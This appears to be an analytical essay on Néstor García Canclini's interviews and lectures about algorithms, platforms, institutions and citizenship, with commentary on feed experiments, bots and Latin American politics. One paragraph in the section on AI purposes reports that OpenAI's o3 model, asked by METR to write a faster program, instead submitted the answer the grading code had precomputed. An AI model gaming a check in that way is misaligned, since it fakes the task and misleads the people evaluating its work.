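# Néstor García Canclini on algorithms, platforms and democracy: interviews and lectures since 2019

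## The interviews of 2020 on algorithmic power and disinformation

On 28 February 2020, Revista Ñ, the culture magazine of the Buenos Aires daily Clarín, published Héctor Pavón's interview with Néstor García Canclini, the Argentine-born anthropologist who has lived in Mexico since 1976. García Canclini discussed the argument of his new book, *Ciudadanos reemplazados por algoritmos* (García Canclini, 2019), or "Citizens Replaced by Algorithms", which describes a "de-citizenisation" in which people keep voting but lose effective power to act as citizens. The interview also circulates in a Portuguese translation.

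Carlos Scolari, who teaches communication at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, conducted a second interview, *La cultura digital cambia la lectura y los modos de estudiarla*. The journal Comunicación reprinted it in 2020, but it dates from 2018. García Canclini mentions in one answer that he is writing in June of that year, while Argentina loses to Croatia at football. The interview presents his argument before the book does, and several passages on Google and YouTube reappear there almost word for word.

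### Data that nobody asked for

García Canclini told Pavón that those in power now have a new way to learn about people. Parties and firms use surveys to answer questions they have already framed, whereas platforms such as Facebook and Google gather data without such questions, and somebody finds patterns in it afterwards. Using those patterns to steer people is called algorithmic governmentality. Manzullo's *Power and the Institution of the Social* traces the term to writers inspired by Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who studied government as the shaping of conduct.

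In an invented race for governor, the ruling party is losing voters under thirty. Working the old way, it hires a pollster, who asks 1,200 people whether crime, prices or jobs worry them most. Forty-one percent choose crime, with a margin of error of three points. The party runs one advertisement about police patrols, which the whole province can see. If rent drove young people away, the poll misses it because rent wasn't one of the options. But a rival or a journalist can read the questionnaire and point out the omission.

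With the new method, nobody writes a question. A platform already has months of clicks, searches, locations and pauses over videos, recorded while people were doing other things. The party's contractor looks for whatever correlates with drifting away from the party and finds, say, 60,000 people who browse flat listings late at night and linger on clips of street robberies. It shows each of two advertisements to 10,000 of them. One draws 200 clicks and the other 260, so the contractor drops the weaker one, writes a new variant and tests again. Rent or resentment of immigrants may now emerge as an issue without anyone having thought of it. The 60,000 never learn that they form a group, the rest of the province never sees the message, and the contractor need not know why it works.

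The contrast is real, but he overstates it. Platforms choose what to record, and they record what helps to sell advertising. A buyer adds the political question later. The two methods also depend on each other. Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy known for data-driven campaigning, started from a questionnaire. About 270,000 people took a personality test through a Facebook app, which also collected data on their friends, up to 87 million accounts in all by Facebook's estimate. Without the test answers, the consultancy would have had no personality traits to predict from the clicks. Raúl Trejo, a Mexican media scholar who commented on the book's draft, rightly told García Canclini that nobody governs with data alone.

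García Canclini also criticizes surveys. He complained to Scolari that reading surveys follow the worries of publishers and booksellers, and only began to include questions about screens in the 2010s, years after social networks appeared. He said that a survey that defines reading in advance imposes that definition on society. The book makes the same criticism of economic polling, saying that governments justified market reforms with surveys whose questions predetermined the answers. Somebody's interests therefore shape the data whether it comes from surveys or algorithms, though with a survey one can at least see whose interests they are.

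### Work without pay

His harsher claim to Pavón was that users work unpaid for the people who will control them. He had argued this at greater length when Scolari asked him to choose between Henry Jenkins, who sees fans as free creators, and Christian Fuchs, who sees them as unpaid workers for big corporations. García Canclini answered that he had not studied fans, but his view was closer to Fuchs's. He said that firms take the value people create in posts, blogs and videos, and called this the exploitation of an unpaid labour force. He also used the geographer David Harvey's term for it, "accumulation by dispossession".

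But he would not call it a plain loss. His best example is the navigation app Waze, where drivers report traffic jams and demonstrations. The reports warn other drivers. They also give governments data they can use to control the protests, a point he takes from the anthropologist Luis Reygadas. Gustavo Lins Ribeiro, another anthropologist he relies on, speaks of a "bait economy" in which Google offers a free service and users hand over intimate information in return.

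The book adds a case where the word "work" fits better. In 2009 Fiat's Brazilian plant invited the public to help design a compact city car. Some 17,000 people sent in 11,000 proposals, and six went on to the next stage. Carmen Bueno Castellanos, who studied the project, considered the collection of ideas open and democratic and thought the expropriation came afterwards. García Canclini disagrees. He argues that the expropriation began with the invitation, because the firm knew from the start that it would discard nearly all the proposals.

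García Canclini's complaint about wages is the weaker part of his claim. Fiat's volunteers knew they were designing something, but somebody who drives home with a phone switched on has not done a job in that sense, and one driver's trace is worth almost nothing until a company pools it with millions of others. His complaint about control holds up better, because a driver who reports a march to spare others the traffic jam also reveals its location to the police, and payment would not change that. García Canclini (2018) had already asked, in *How to Research the Communicational Era of Capitalism*, how to define the relations between companies, workers, consumers and users, and the interviews do not really settle the question.

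### False news and puzzling majorities

García Canclini also told Pavón that platforms interfere in election campaigns and pass off false news as true. In the book's examples, however, political actors spread the falsehoods, and the platforms carried them and were slow to act. After the fire at Notre-Dame in 2019, posts claimed that Muslim groups had celebrated it and that a mosque was planned for the site. Others accused Brazilian teachers of inciting their pupils to disorder. He names Santiago Abascal, leader of the Spanish party Vox, and Jair Bolsonaro among those who passed such stories on. As evidence of the platforms' slowness, he cites the Canadian political scientist Ronald Deibert, who says that more than 80% of the accounts that spread false information during the 2016 US campaign were still active in 2018. That is a serious charge of negligence, and perhaps of profiting from it,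 but "interfere" suggests intent, which needs other evidence.

In both the book and the Pavón interview, García Canclini asks why majorities elect leaders who act against their interests. His hardest case is Brazil in 2018, where women, gay people and Black people were among those who voted for Bolsonaro, a former army officer who praised torture. He blames corrupt parties that would not admit their faults, including the Workers' Party, rather than relying on algorithms to explain the vote. He also draws on the philosopher Judith Butler's idea that people who live precariously come to value policing and state control.

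He also notices that former admirers of Lula, the Workers' Party president, switched to Bolsonaro. This is awkward for his thesis, because feeds that group people with others like them ought to harden their opinions. He calls the switch curious and moves on, but it deserves more attention, since a theory of algorithmic sorting has to explain why some people change sides. His argument also relies heavily on the phrase "against their interests". A shopkeeper who has been robbed twice and votes for the candidate who promises more police is following an interest, even if that candidate later cuts the shopkeeper's pension. In the book, García Canclini asks whether security alone could explain such a vote, in a tone that implies it could not, though for some voters it might.

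### Hackers with opposite targets

García Canclini distinguishes hackers who expose the powerful from those who intrude on the lives of ordinary citizens to take their data or influence their votes. In the book the first group includes Julian Assange of WikiLeaks and Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by US intelligence. He uses the word broadly enough to include a "light" hacking that consists of ignoring the system. He also concedes that the right hacks, and quotes the novelist Teju Cole, who described Donald Trump as a hacker who had identified white resentment as the weak point of American politics.

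Sorting hacks by their victim is a sensible start, and it explains how García Canclini can admire Snowden and fear data thieves without contradiction. But it does not work for every case. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party, and WikiLeaks published them. The leak exposed powerful people, but it was also a foreign state's intervention in another country's election, so Assange, one of García Canclini's own examples, fits both categories. Who did the hacking, and why, also matters. García Canclini gets close to this when he asks who decides what counts as common property once hackers have opened it up.

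### Whose problem is it?

He was equally reluctant to call machines intelligent, and drew on Markus Gabriel, a philosopher at the University of Bonn who had visited Argentina in June 2019. Gabriel's *En torno a la inteligencia artificial* collects the three lectures from that visit. IHU Unisinos (2019) introduced him to Brazilian readers as a critic both of the companies that own social platforms and of naive or cynical ideas about artificial intelligence. Following Gabriel, García Canclini told Pavón that a person has problems to solve and a phone does not.

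The book argues at length with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, partly over a definition. Harari defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and consciousness as the ability to feel, so by his definition a phone that finds the quickest route to a hospital is intelligent. For Gabriel and García Canclini, a problem must be a problem for somebody, and the phone does not need to get to the hospital. Both positions are coherent, but they answer different questions.

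The AI agents of 2026 plan and finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day, and AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. The remark about the phone was wrong if read as a forecast of what machines would be unable to do, but it has aged much better as a remark about purposes. An agent books a flight because its user wants to travel, and if it steers the user towards one airline, the user has reason to ask who earns the commission. García Canclini had already argued in reply to Harari that the trouble was that so few companies and governments programme bots and reap the results, not that bots might one day decide for themselves.

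That reply fits AI agents less well in one respect. In 2025 the evaluation group METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a faster program, and the model instead found the answer that the grading code had already computed and submitted it. Nobody at OpenAI or METR wanted this. People are still responsible, because they built and trained the system, but it is harder to say whose purpose it served. His account deals better with owners who misuse a machine than with a machine that its owners fail to direct.

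### What happened when researchers changed the feed

Of these claims, experiments can test only the one about political influence. The largest set of experiments took place during the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta changed what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw. They published the results from 2023 onwards. Andrew Guess and colleagues studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users, and gave a random part of each group a chronological feed instead of the one ranked by Meta's algorithm. Over three months, those users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so the algorithm had been showing users less of both. Their political attitudes, polarisation and knowledge did not measurably change.

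Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with 23,377 Facebook users and cut what the treated group saw from like-minded sources by about a third. None of the eight measures of attitude, which included belief in false claims, changed. A 2025 study by Hunt Allcott and colleagues came closest to the invented governor's race. For six weeks before the vote, they removed political advertisements for randomly chosen users, in samples of 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. They found no detectable effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates, and noted that most presidential advertisements went to a party's own supporters anyway.

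Taken alone, these results would count against García Canclini, but Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta was running emergency measures against misinformation during part of the study. They estimated that these measures cut users' views of misinformation by about a quarter, so the ordinary feed in the comparison showed less of it than usual.

More recent work on X, formerly Twitter, finds that the order of posts in a feed affects how users feel about the opposing party. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that reordered the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, without the company's help. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and the extension moved them down for some users and up for others. On a scale of 0 to 100, warmth towards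 the opposing party rose by about two points when the extension moved these posts down and fell by about two points when it moved them up. The researchers compare a change of this size to roughly three years of ordinary change in the United States.

Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) revisited the choice between a ranked and a chronological feed in a study of nearly 5,000 American users of X over seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Trump. Those who switched the algorithm off did not move back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. This may explain much of the lack of an effect in the 2020 Facebook experiment, which took the algorithm away from people who had already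 used it for years.

So a feed can modestly shift political opinion on some platforms, which gives García Canclini some support but does not show that algorithms have replaced citizens. Experiments that reorder posts also cannot test much of what he told Pavón, such as whether users are unpaid workers or what a government does with a driver's report of a march. They compare people who see different feeds but the same parties and newspapers, so if platforms have changed how politicians campaign, the change affects both groups and the comparison misses it. All of these experiments took place in the United States. In the Brazilian election that puzzled him most, much of the false news spread through WhatsApp groups, which show messages in the order people send them, without ranking them.

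## The pandemic lecture of October 2020 on platforms and institutions

On 6 October 2020, García Canclini became the first foreign holder of the Olavo Setubal Chair of Art, Culture and Science at the University of São Paulo. The pandemic kept him in Mexico City, so the university held the ceremony as a series of online videos. In the Pavón interview seven months earlier, he had discussed how platforms affect voters. In his opening lecture, *Las instituciones fuera de lugar* (García Canclini, 2020), or "Institutions Out of Place", he asked in what sense one could call Google, Facebook or Netflix institutions.

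### A title borrowed from Roberto Schwarz

The title adapts "As ideias fora do lugar" (Ideas Out of Place), a 1973 essay by the Brazilian critic Roberto Schwarz. Schwarz asked how Brazil's constitution of 1824 could copy parts of the French Declaration of the Rights of Man while the country kept slaves. In Europe, talk of free and equal individuals at least matched appearances, since factory workers did agree to a wage. It didn't in Brazil, where slaves worked the plantations and free men without land depended on the favour of landowners. García Canclini recalls the anthem of the Republic, written in 1890, two years after abolition, in which Brazilians declare that they cannot believe there were once slaves in so noble a country.

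When he wrote *Culturas híbridas* (Hybrid Cultures) in the late 1980s, he had already used the essay to describe Latin American countries that had modern art and laws without an equally modern society. In 2020, he said that the economy of favour persisted as clientelism and corruption, whichever party governed.

He told his audience that he was borrowing Schwarz's astonishment more than his argument, and the argument fits only loosely. The liberal ideas Schwarz described came from abroad to a society that worked differently. Latin America has had parliaments, schools and museums for a long time, and García Canclini complains that life has changed around them. "Out of date" would describe that better, and he calls political institutions anachronistic in *Néstor García Canclini*, an interview in Pesquisa FAPESP, the magazine of São Paulo's research foundation. The digital companies are closer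 to Schwarz's case, since they arrived from abroad with a language of openness that doesn't describe how they make money.

### Is Netflix an institution?

García Canclini searched Google Scholar and Academia.edu for recent rethinking of the word "institution", found almost none, and used two reference works from the 1990s instead. The French dictionary of ethnology and anthropology edited by Pierre Bonte and Michel Izard defines an institution as any organised arrangement that serves to keep a society running or to reproduce it. People must have created it deliberately and must accept its legitimacy, at least tacitly. This definition covers both marriage and universities. Tim O'Sullivan, in a handbook of communication and cultural studies, defines institutions as the enduring structures that regulate and organise a society and constrain and control individuals.

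Both definitions involve duration, regularity and the reproduction of society, in which a society passes on its ways of living to new members, as a school does with each year's intake. García Canclini thinks platforms fit this description poorly, because people have moved from the Walkman and the cassette to Spotify and YouTube, and from radio to podcasts, and the digital world favours new habits over steady ones. He thinks Bonte and Izard's wording might still cover platforms, because an "arrangement" needs no building or organisation chart.

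García Canclini's examples mix gadgets, such as the Walkman, with companies and habits. In October 2020 Netflix was 23 years old, Google 22 and Facebook 16. They were young compared with universities, but not compared with Brazilian cultural policies. If duration is the test, Netflix passes more easily than Brazil's ministry of culture did, which Bolsonaro abolished in 2019. In the discussion that accompanied the lecture, which García Canclini, Teixeira Coelho and Pinochet Cobos (2021) published as *Instituições ou plataformas*, Teixeira Coelho, an emeritus professor at São Paulo, counted 21 Brazilian ministers of culture in 23 years.

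García Canclini also overlooked a large literature on institutions in economics and political science. In 1990 the economist Douglass North defined institutions as the rules of the game and organisations as the players. By that definition Facebook is an organisation, while its rules about what members may post and whose posts others see first are an institution. The distinction would have helped him, because a company can last for decades while the habits it encourages change every year.

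García Canclini's argument was stronger when he turned to what platforms do to social ties. Citing a thesis by Javier González de Rivera, he accepted that digital institutions socialise people as the family, the school and the factory do. But they also loosen ties that those older institutions had formed, and they set generations and educational groups at odds over how to deal with one another. His account of how this happens, though, explained who has power but little about how people learn to behave. He described a handful of corporations that control participation worldwide, take users' data and interfere in national and local institutions through processes far more opaque than a city government's.

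The 2019 book handles this better, in a short chapter called "Aplicaciones vs. instituciones". García Canclini writes that institutions such as the family or the factory used to be the evidence that one had company. He then describes small changes in manners. People can take hours to answer a text message, which gives them time to compose a reply and hide a reaction their voice would have revealed. He mentions a drawing by the Spanish cartoonist El Roto in which a teenager with a finger over a phone says that parents are an app. He admits that he has found no research on how apps compete with the family or the workplace, so these points, though perceptive, rest on his own observation.

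In the lecture he ends up calling the companies "digital mega-institutions" anyway, without having settled whether they qualify.

### The counter and the search box

García Canclini found a more useful approach in the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who used the term "expert systems" for the technical and professional systems that organise large areas of life and that people rely on without understanding them. An airline passenger cannot inspect the engines, and Giddens remarked that much of the reassurance comes from the crew's calm good cheer. Giddens called the places where laypeople meet such a system its access points. Honorio Velasco Maíllo and a group of Spanish anthropologists studied these in *La sonrisa de la institución* (The Institution's Smile), looking at counters and reception rooms, where staff represent an organisation that the public otherwise does not see. They define an institution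 as any formal agency that pursues its ends through expert knowledge.

Google is an institution by that definition, and so is an insurance company. García Canclini worries that people who deal with such institutions become clients, policyholders or users, and everyone forgets that they are citizens. His idea can be taken further than he takes it. A clerk can explain a decision, feel embarrassed about it or fetch a supervisor, but somebody locked out of a Facebook account usually gets a form. Having no staff at their access points is a more exact criticism of platforms than being more opaque than a government, since most residents don't know how their city hall works either, though they do know where it is.

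### Has anything replaced anything?

Most of the evidence in the lecture is against replacement, although the title of García Canclini's book refers to algorithms replacing citizens. Mexican cinemas lost half their audience between 1976 and 1994, while video recorders were spreading. After multiplexes arrived, attendance grew fivefold in 25 years, and Mexico came to rank fourth in the world for cinemas and cinema-goers. Audiences were shrinking in Germany, France and Italy but growing in China, South Korea, Poland, Russia and Turkey. García Canclini concludes that home screens changed the role of the cinema but did not replace it, and that the result varies by country.

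Together, his figures imply that Mexican cinema attendance is two and a half times its 1976 level. The population roughly doubled over the same period, so attendance per person grew much less. Multiplexes did replace single-screen neighbourhood cinemas, but ticket sales don't show this, or whether the people who stopped going in the 1980s were the ones who came back.

He gave figures to support the complaint about reading surveys that he had made to Scolari. Brazil's 2011 survey, by the Instituto Pró-Livro, counted as a reader anyone who had read at least part of a book in the previous three months. It also found that 20% of those aged 5 to 17 went online every day and another 23% did so some days each week. Forty percent said they used the internet for schoolwork or research, and 42% to meet people and exchange messages. These activities all involve reading, and often writing, so by counting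 only books the survey missed a great deal of reading.

But García Canclini goes on to say that people read no less than before, which these figures cannot support, since they show that nobody had measured it. They are also consistent with teenagers giving up novels for messages, which would be a replacement even if they now read more words in total. His advice to ask when and how people read before asking how much is sensible for an anthropologist, but it sets aside the comparison with the past that he had just made.

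Lockdown seemed to García Canclini to confirm that print, live events and online culture complement one another. In some areas and educational groups, people were reading more books, e-mails and online newspapers. Television had regained viewers. Even fixed telephone lines, in decline since the end of the last century, had grown by up to 40% in Mexico's large cities, because people needed the internet at home. But lockdown is a poor test of preferences, because governments had closed the cinemas and nobody could choose between seeing a film there and watching one at home.

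He sounded less comfortable in early 2021, when he told Pesquisa FAPESP that people had taken refuge in apps and that the owners of platforms had grown stronger. His example was Zoom, which he said went from 10 million subscribers at the end of 2019 to 300 million users in March 2020. Zoom's figures counted daily meeting participants, so one person could be counted several times, and it reached 300 million in April, but the growth was still enormous. García Canclini, Melo and Brizuela (2023), in *Research Notebooks*, wrote that the pandemic had radicalised a "partial replacement" of events in closed venues by streaming at home.

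In his book, García Canclini treats the replacement named in the title as partial. He writes that he does not mean that technology devours citizenship, and that people who reject the parties may commit themselves to feminist, neighbourhood or student movements. He also notes that forecasts of the end of bookshops and publishers had failed. In an interview with Pesquisa FAPESP, he raised the question of whether apps would replace institutions and answered that he didn't think so, but that it needed study. He has thought this way for thirty years. *Culturas híbridas* argues that modernity in Latin America lives alongside tradition and does not replace it. A small revision to the lecture points the same way. In the 2020 text, the digital world encourages the "substitution" of behaviours, but in the version that García Canclini, Teixeira Coelho and colleagues (2021) published in *La institucionalidad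 de la cultura y los cambios socioculturales*, it encourages their "intermittency".

García Canclini's position is consistent if one distinguishes between what audiences do and who holds power. People can watch Netflix and still go to the cinema, but often only one body can make a given decision. If a platform decides which political messages may circulate, a parliament or court has not decided it, and "replaced" could be the right word. Cinema ticket sales and reading surveys are evidence about audiences, so they neither support nor refute the claim in the title, which is stronger than anything he argues in the lecture.

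### Defending what he had criticised

In São Paulo, García Canclini gave some of his own reasons to dislike institutions. During Juan Perón's first government, when Argentine state schools taught Catholicism, his primary school took the evangelical and Jewish children out of the room and gave them a class in morals. At 16 he left the Baptist church. He read Marxist authors whom his philosophy teachers ignored. Later, cultural policy disappointed him, and he turned to avant-garde artists and to audiences, hoping they would shake up its bureaucracies.

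García Canclini now called saving institutions a priority, even for people who continued to criticise them. He listed universities, public hospitals and civil society organisations, as well as parliaments and courts, which he described as corrupted. He had watched governments cut budgets, close culture ministries and disregard scientists while digital corporations expanded. He said that people like him wanted a society to remain, not only markets fighting one another. The argument is comparative, since voters can at least try to reform a bad public hospital but have no such power over Google. He told Pesquisa FAPESP that the position was ambivalent, because critics doubt that institutions work but know that they cannot do without them. He hoped that digital procedures would reduce bureaucracy, but noted that only part of the population is connected.

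Teixeira Coelho partly supported and partly undermined this defence. He found O'Sullivan's definition one-sided, because institutions also make it possible for individuals to develop. But he distinguished museums and cultural centres from the apparatus of state cultural policy above them, which he said might as well not exist. García Canclini answered that the state still has a responsibility. He suggested that ministries and museums should work as "platforms", meaning open frameworks where artists and communities can experiment. He suspected that the word came from the digital companies, and he conceded that a state rethought around society's needs seemed to him utopian and unachievable.

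The Chilean anthropologist Carla Pinochet Cobos, the third speaker, warned that communities distrust this vocabulary when they suspect it serves those in power more than it serves them. She was right to worry, since "platform" is an attractive word partly because it leaves out who sets the rules, which is what García Canclini objects to in Facebook. He also gave no criterion for deciding when an institution can no longer be saved, and anyone defending corrupted courts needs one.

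### Schools, museums and a biennial

García Canclini began with Argentina and Brazil, which had paid poor families on condition that they sent their children to school. In his research on readers, he had met parents who paid their children for each book they read. Several governments had given out vouchers for books, museums and shows, including Italy's, which gave 18-year-olds 500 euros. He asked why things he had thought so valuable now needed "artificial respiration". The cases differ, though, because a family that depends on a child's earnings may value school highly and still need the money.

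García Canclini also discussed whether to reopen classrooms during the pandemic, quoting a Brazilian mother who would rather her son lose a school year than his life. He concluded from this that people must rethink what it means to educate, including unequal access and the role of voices and bodies in the classroom, but he made no proposal.

García Canclini said some museums were trying to go beyond interactive videos, downloadable guides and data on how long visitors look at things. He asked whether they could help form citizens who understand other cultures and the duties of living together. Pinochet Cobos gave examples from Chile, where museums had also become soup kitchens and community gardens.

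His best example is the 12th Mercosur Biennial, an art exhibition in Porto Alegre in southern Brazil. The organisers of about twenty biennials postponed them in 2020, but the curator Andrea Giunta and her team opened theirs online on 16 April. They posted videos that artists had recorded on their phones in isolation, along with the teaching programmes for schools that the biennial had offered for years. Giunta said that no online map could replace a curator's experience of walking through the rooms while installing a show and feeling how each work affects the ones near it. But anyone could now put together a route through the works, which only the curators had done before.

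The curator is describing her own exhibition and gives no figures on who visited or how long they stayed, but her account is more helpful than the dictionaries on the question about Netflix. The biennial remained an institution when it moved online because its organizers kept meeting their obligations to the city's schools and the artists. Netflix, by contrast, can remove a film overnight and has no obligation to explain the decision to its subscribers.

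## From users to citizens: his statements from 2021 to 2026

Late in 2021, two Brazilian media scholars interviewed García Canclini by video link to Mexico City. Escosteguy and Ribas (2022) published the conversation in the São Paulo journal MATRIZes as *Reordenações e Dissidências da Cultura nas Institucionalidades Digitais na América Latina*. In his lecture a year earlier, he had worried that people who deal with large organisations forget that they are citizens. When his interviewers asked whether citizenship needs suitable institutions as well as technology, he said it did, but that the idea of an institution needed rethinking.

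### What users cannot do

García Canclini said that people who write messages, reply, and like or comment on posts on Instagram are users and even produsers, who create content as they use the service. But they don't change Instagram itself, and they have very little power to refuse what the company does with their data. He did not yet consider produsers citizens, because being a citizen in the precise sense means changing institutions.

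His definition of a citizen is demanding, since a single voter cannot change a parliament either. Voters do have a recognised way of changing it together. Facebook offered something similar from 2009, when it began letting users vote on changes to its rules, with a binding result if 30% of them took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted, and 88% opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. Facebook had a billion users by then, so the vote fell hundreds of millions short of the threshold and the company went ahead. The episode supports García Canclini because the company had set the threshold and could scrap the procedure, though it is awkward for him that fewer than one user in a thousand voted.

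Users can sometimes refuse what a company does with their data, but they may need a state's help. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training its artificial intelligence on Brazilians' public posts or face a daily fine of 50,000 reais. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users and give them a simpler way to object.

García Canclini's distinction between produsers and citizens was harder to apply a year later, in August 2025, when Felipe Bressanim, a Brazilian YouTuber known as Felca, posted a video about adults who make money from sexualised footage of children. He opened a new account to show how quickly the recommendations led to more of it. Tens of millions of people watched the video, and that same month Congress passed a bill on children's safety online that it had been considering since 2022. A produser had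 used a platform to help change the rules that platforms must obey. García Canclini leaves room for such cases, since he told Escosteguy and Ribas that citizenship also forms in virtual settings, where people can mobilise and find alternatives to failed states and parties. His distinction therefore works better for activities than for people, because Felca was both a produser and a citizen.

### Consumption and access

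In a 1995 book, García Canclini argued that people become citizens partly through what they consume. He still thought so in 2021, "with changes". He explained that some communication researchers now use "consumption" only for goods that people find at a place in a city, such as a cinema, a theatre or a festival in a park, and "access" for culture that people get through a network. Digital networks like today's did not exist when he wrote the book, so he now wanted to study people as consumers, users and produsers.

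He did not explain how the distinction affects citizenship, but it has practical consequences. If a cinema in Guadalajara turns away a woman in a wheelchair, the rest of the queue sees it happen, and she can complain to the city that licenses the building. A subscriber whose streaming service drops a film has no other customers around him, and the company may be in California. But networks also connect people who are in different places. In the 2019 book, García Canclini writes of migrants who keep in touch with relatives online and eat arepas or ceviche with compatriots abroad, which he calls almost an experience of citizenship. He notes that Ecuador, Honduras, Mexico, Uruguay and Venezuela each have between 10% and 25% of their population abroad.

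He also now prefers "interculturality" to his best-known term, "hybridity", partly because he had sometimes discussed hybridity in ways that unintentionally implied cultures were being reconciled, and the newer word leaves more room for conflict.

### Bots in Mexican politics

Near the end of the interview, García Canclini himself brought up bots, which are accounts run by software. He said people were not fighting only against corporations, and that every party in Mexico's latest elections, whether in the governing coalition or the opposition, had used bots. He had been reading a column in El País by the novelist Antonio Ortuño about "digital hitmen" who attack whoever opposes their side. He thought this neutralised the space where people can weigh one another's arguments, and called the situation rather desperate.

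He did not explain how this happens, but one can imagine a case in which a reporter publishes a story about a governor's contracts and, within an hour, 3,000 accounts call her a thief. Readers can't tell how much of the anger is real. Some who believe her keep quiet, and she spends the day answering insults, although nobody has refuted anything in her story.

For his claim that every party did this, he offered only his own observation and Ortuño's column. One well-documented abuse in the 2021 election involved people instead of bots. Mexico's Green Party, an ally of the government, paid around a hundred influencers to promote it during the days when the law forbids campaigning. The electoral authority fined the party about 41 million pesos and took away its broadcast advertising for a year. It could do so because the influencers had posted under their own names, whereas an investigator who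 finds a bot network still has to discover who paid for it.

García Canclini also complained that scandals on social networks and in the international press lasted a day, or a week at most, and rarely touched on the murder of women, the regions that drug cartels have made uninhabitable or young people's insecure incomes. Bots can't be the whole explanation, since he was talking about newspapers too. But if he is right that political parties use bots, reform becomes harder, because politicians would have to ban something they use themselves.

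### Institutions as a verb

García Canclini said he likes to turn "institution" into a verb, to describe what movements do when they try to organise and structure social life. He speaks of "performative institutions", borrowing from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that to say "I promise" is to do something rather than describe it. His examples, the Museo del Barro in Asunción, Paraguay, and Peru's Micromuseo, come from a 2016 book by Carla Pinochet Cobos, who had taken part in the São Paulo discussion. A performative museum takes shape through people's dealings with one another and may have no building.

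A little later he describes Facebook in similar terms, saying that nobody cares where its headquarters are because it operates in a transnational, opaque and virtual way. Having no building is therefore not a virtue in itself, and the important question is who can change the rules. Austin's theory raises another difficulty, because "I now pronounce you married" works only if the speaker is entitled to marry people. So a performance of this kind depends on an existing institution.

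Brazil's Aldir Blanc law fits that pattern. Congress passed it in June 2020 to help the cultural sector through the pandemic, and named it after a songwriter who had died of Covid-19 that May. García Canclini thought the participation behind it had no equal in Latin America. People organised online, first to write the law and get it through Congress, and then to get the money paid. Their online activity took effect because Congress voted for the law. Most municipalities had no culture council and had to create one to receive their share.

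The law distributed about three billion reais from the National Culture Fund, according to Leal (2023), who reviewed the São Paulo chair's final book. It paid cultural workers a monthly income, subsidized venues and cultural businesses, and funded projects through public calls. Its definition of a cultural space ranged from museums to quilombola communities, which trace their origins to people who escaped slavery.

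The book appeared in Portuguese in 2022 and in Spanish a year later, as *Emergencias culturales* (García Canclini, Brizuela and colleagues, 2023). The title refers both to the pandemic and to the cultural sector's loss of money and institutions over the preceding years. Leal cites figures from the industry federation Firjan showing that Brazil's performing arts and heritage sectors shrank by more than 20% between 2017 and 2020. In her chapter on the law, Sharine Melo criticises the federal regulations and the poor training of many local officials but judges the result positive overall. She works for Brazil's federal arts foundation, so she knows the system well but isn't a detached judge. Juan Ignacio Brizuela did fieldwork with community culture groups in the interior of Bahia.

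In his introduction, García Canclini connects the crisis in culture with the break-up of old parties in elections, where he says fewer people vote every year. But in Mexico, one of the book's two countries, turnout in midterm elections rose from about 48% in 2015 to 53% in 2021.

He was surprised that Brazil had produced the law while Mexico's federal culture budget had been falling for a decade. Foreigners saw Brazil as the country of Bolsonaro and Mexico as a country whose government cared about the poor.

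Escosteguy and Ribas asked how a temporary law could institutionalise anything. García Canclini conceded the point and said they would have to do another study in two years. In July 2022 Congress overrode Bolsonaro's veto and created a national policy under the same name, worth three billion reais a year for five years. Congress made the policy permanent in 2025.

### Chile's two referendums

He had greater hopes for Chile, where protests in 2019 had led to a process to replace the constitution of the dictator Augusto Pinochet. In most of Latin America, he said, people were fighting institutions that had little chance of changing, but Chileans seemed to be transforming theirs. He credited the Mapuche and other indigenous groups, women and secondary-school students. He said 78% of the population had asked for a new, egalitarian constitution with indigenous people among its authors. He was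 delighted that Pinochet's political heirs and the traditional parties had not won the third of the vote that would have let them veto its contents.

The 78% was a share of those who voted in October 2020, when nearly half the electorate did not vote. Voters chose whether to have a new constitution and what kind of body should write it. The ballot did not mention equality or indigenous authors, and Congress reserved seats for indigenous peoples only two months later. The claim about the veto is correct for the right alone, which won 37 of the 155 seats, but the right and the traditional centre-left together had more than the third needed for a veto.

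On 4 September 2022, with voting now compulsory, 62% of voters rejected the draft. The millions of additional voters do not fully explain the defeat, because the number in favour fell from about 5.9 million in 2020 to 4.9 million. A second elected body then wrote a more conservative text. The body's largest party was the Republicans of José Antonio Kast, who has defended Pinochet's record. In December 2023, 56% of voters rejected that draft too. The much-amended 1980 constitution remains in force. Kast won the presidency in December 2025.

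García Canclini was wrong to treat a vote against the old constitution as a vote for what the movements wanted. He had called the situation very hard to predict, and he can't be blamed for failing to foresee Kast. The referendums also show a problem with his definition of a citizen. Chileans had as much power over an institution as voters ever get, and they voted twice to keep the existing constitution. If citizenship means changing institutions, they failed to act as citizens, which can't be right. Having the power to change an institution must be enough, even if people don't use it.

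### Who holds platforms to account

García Canclini did not propose a law on platforms in the MATRIZes interview. Three years earlier, in *Cómo investigar la era comunicacional del capitalismo* (2018), he had contrasted opaque algorithms with users whose data are transparent, and had described demands for accountability as "utopias". Much of his criticism in the introduction to the 2019 book is of governments, which never created an Ibero-American public television service or made lasting tax agreements to help distribute the region's own work, and which left the merging of digital media almost entirely to giant firms. This suggests public alternatives to the platforms more than rules for them. The publisher, UNSAM Edita, summarises the book as crediting social movements with victories on privacy and on checking information, but with little success against authoritarian politics and markets.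 None of these passages specifies what companies should be legally required to disclose.

Platform accountability looks less utopian now than in 2018. The European Union's Digital Services Act, fully in force since 2024, requires the largest platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and give approved researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access.

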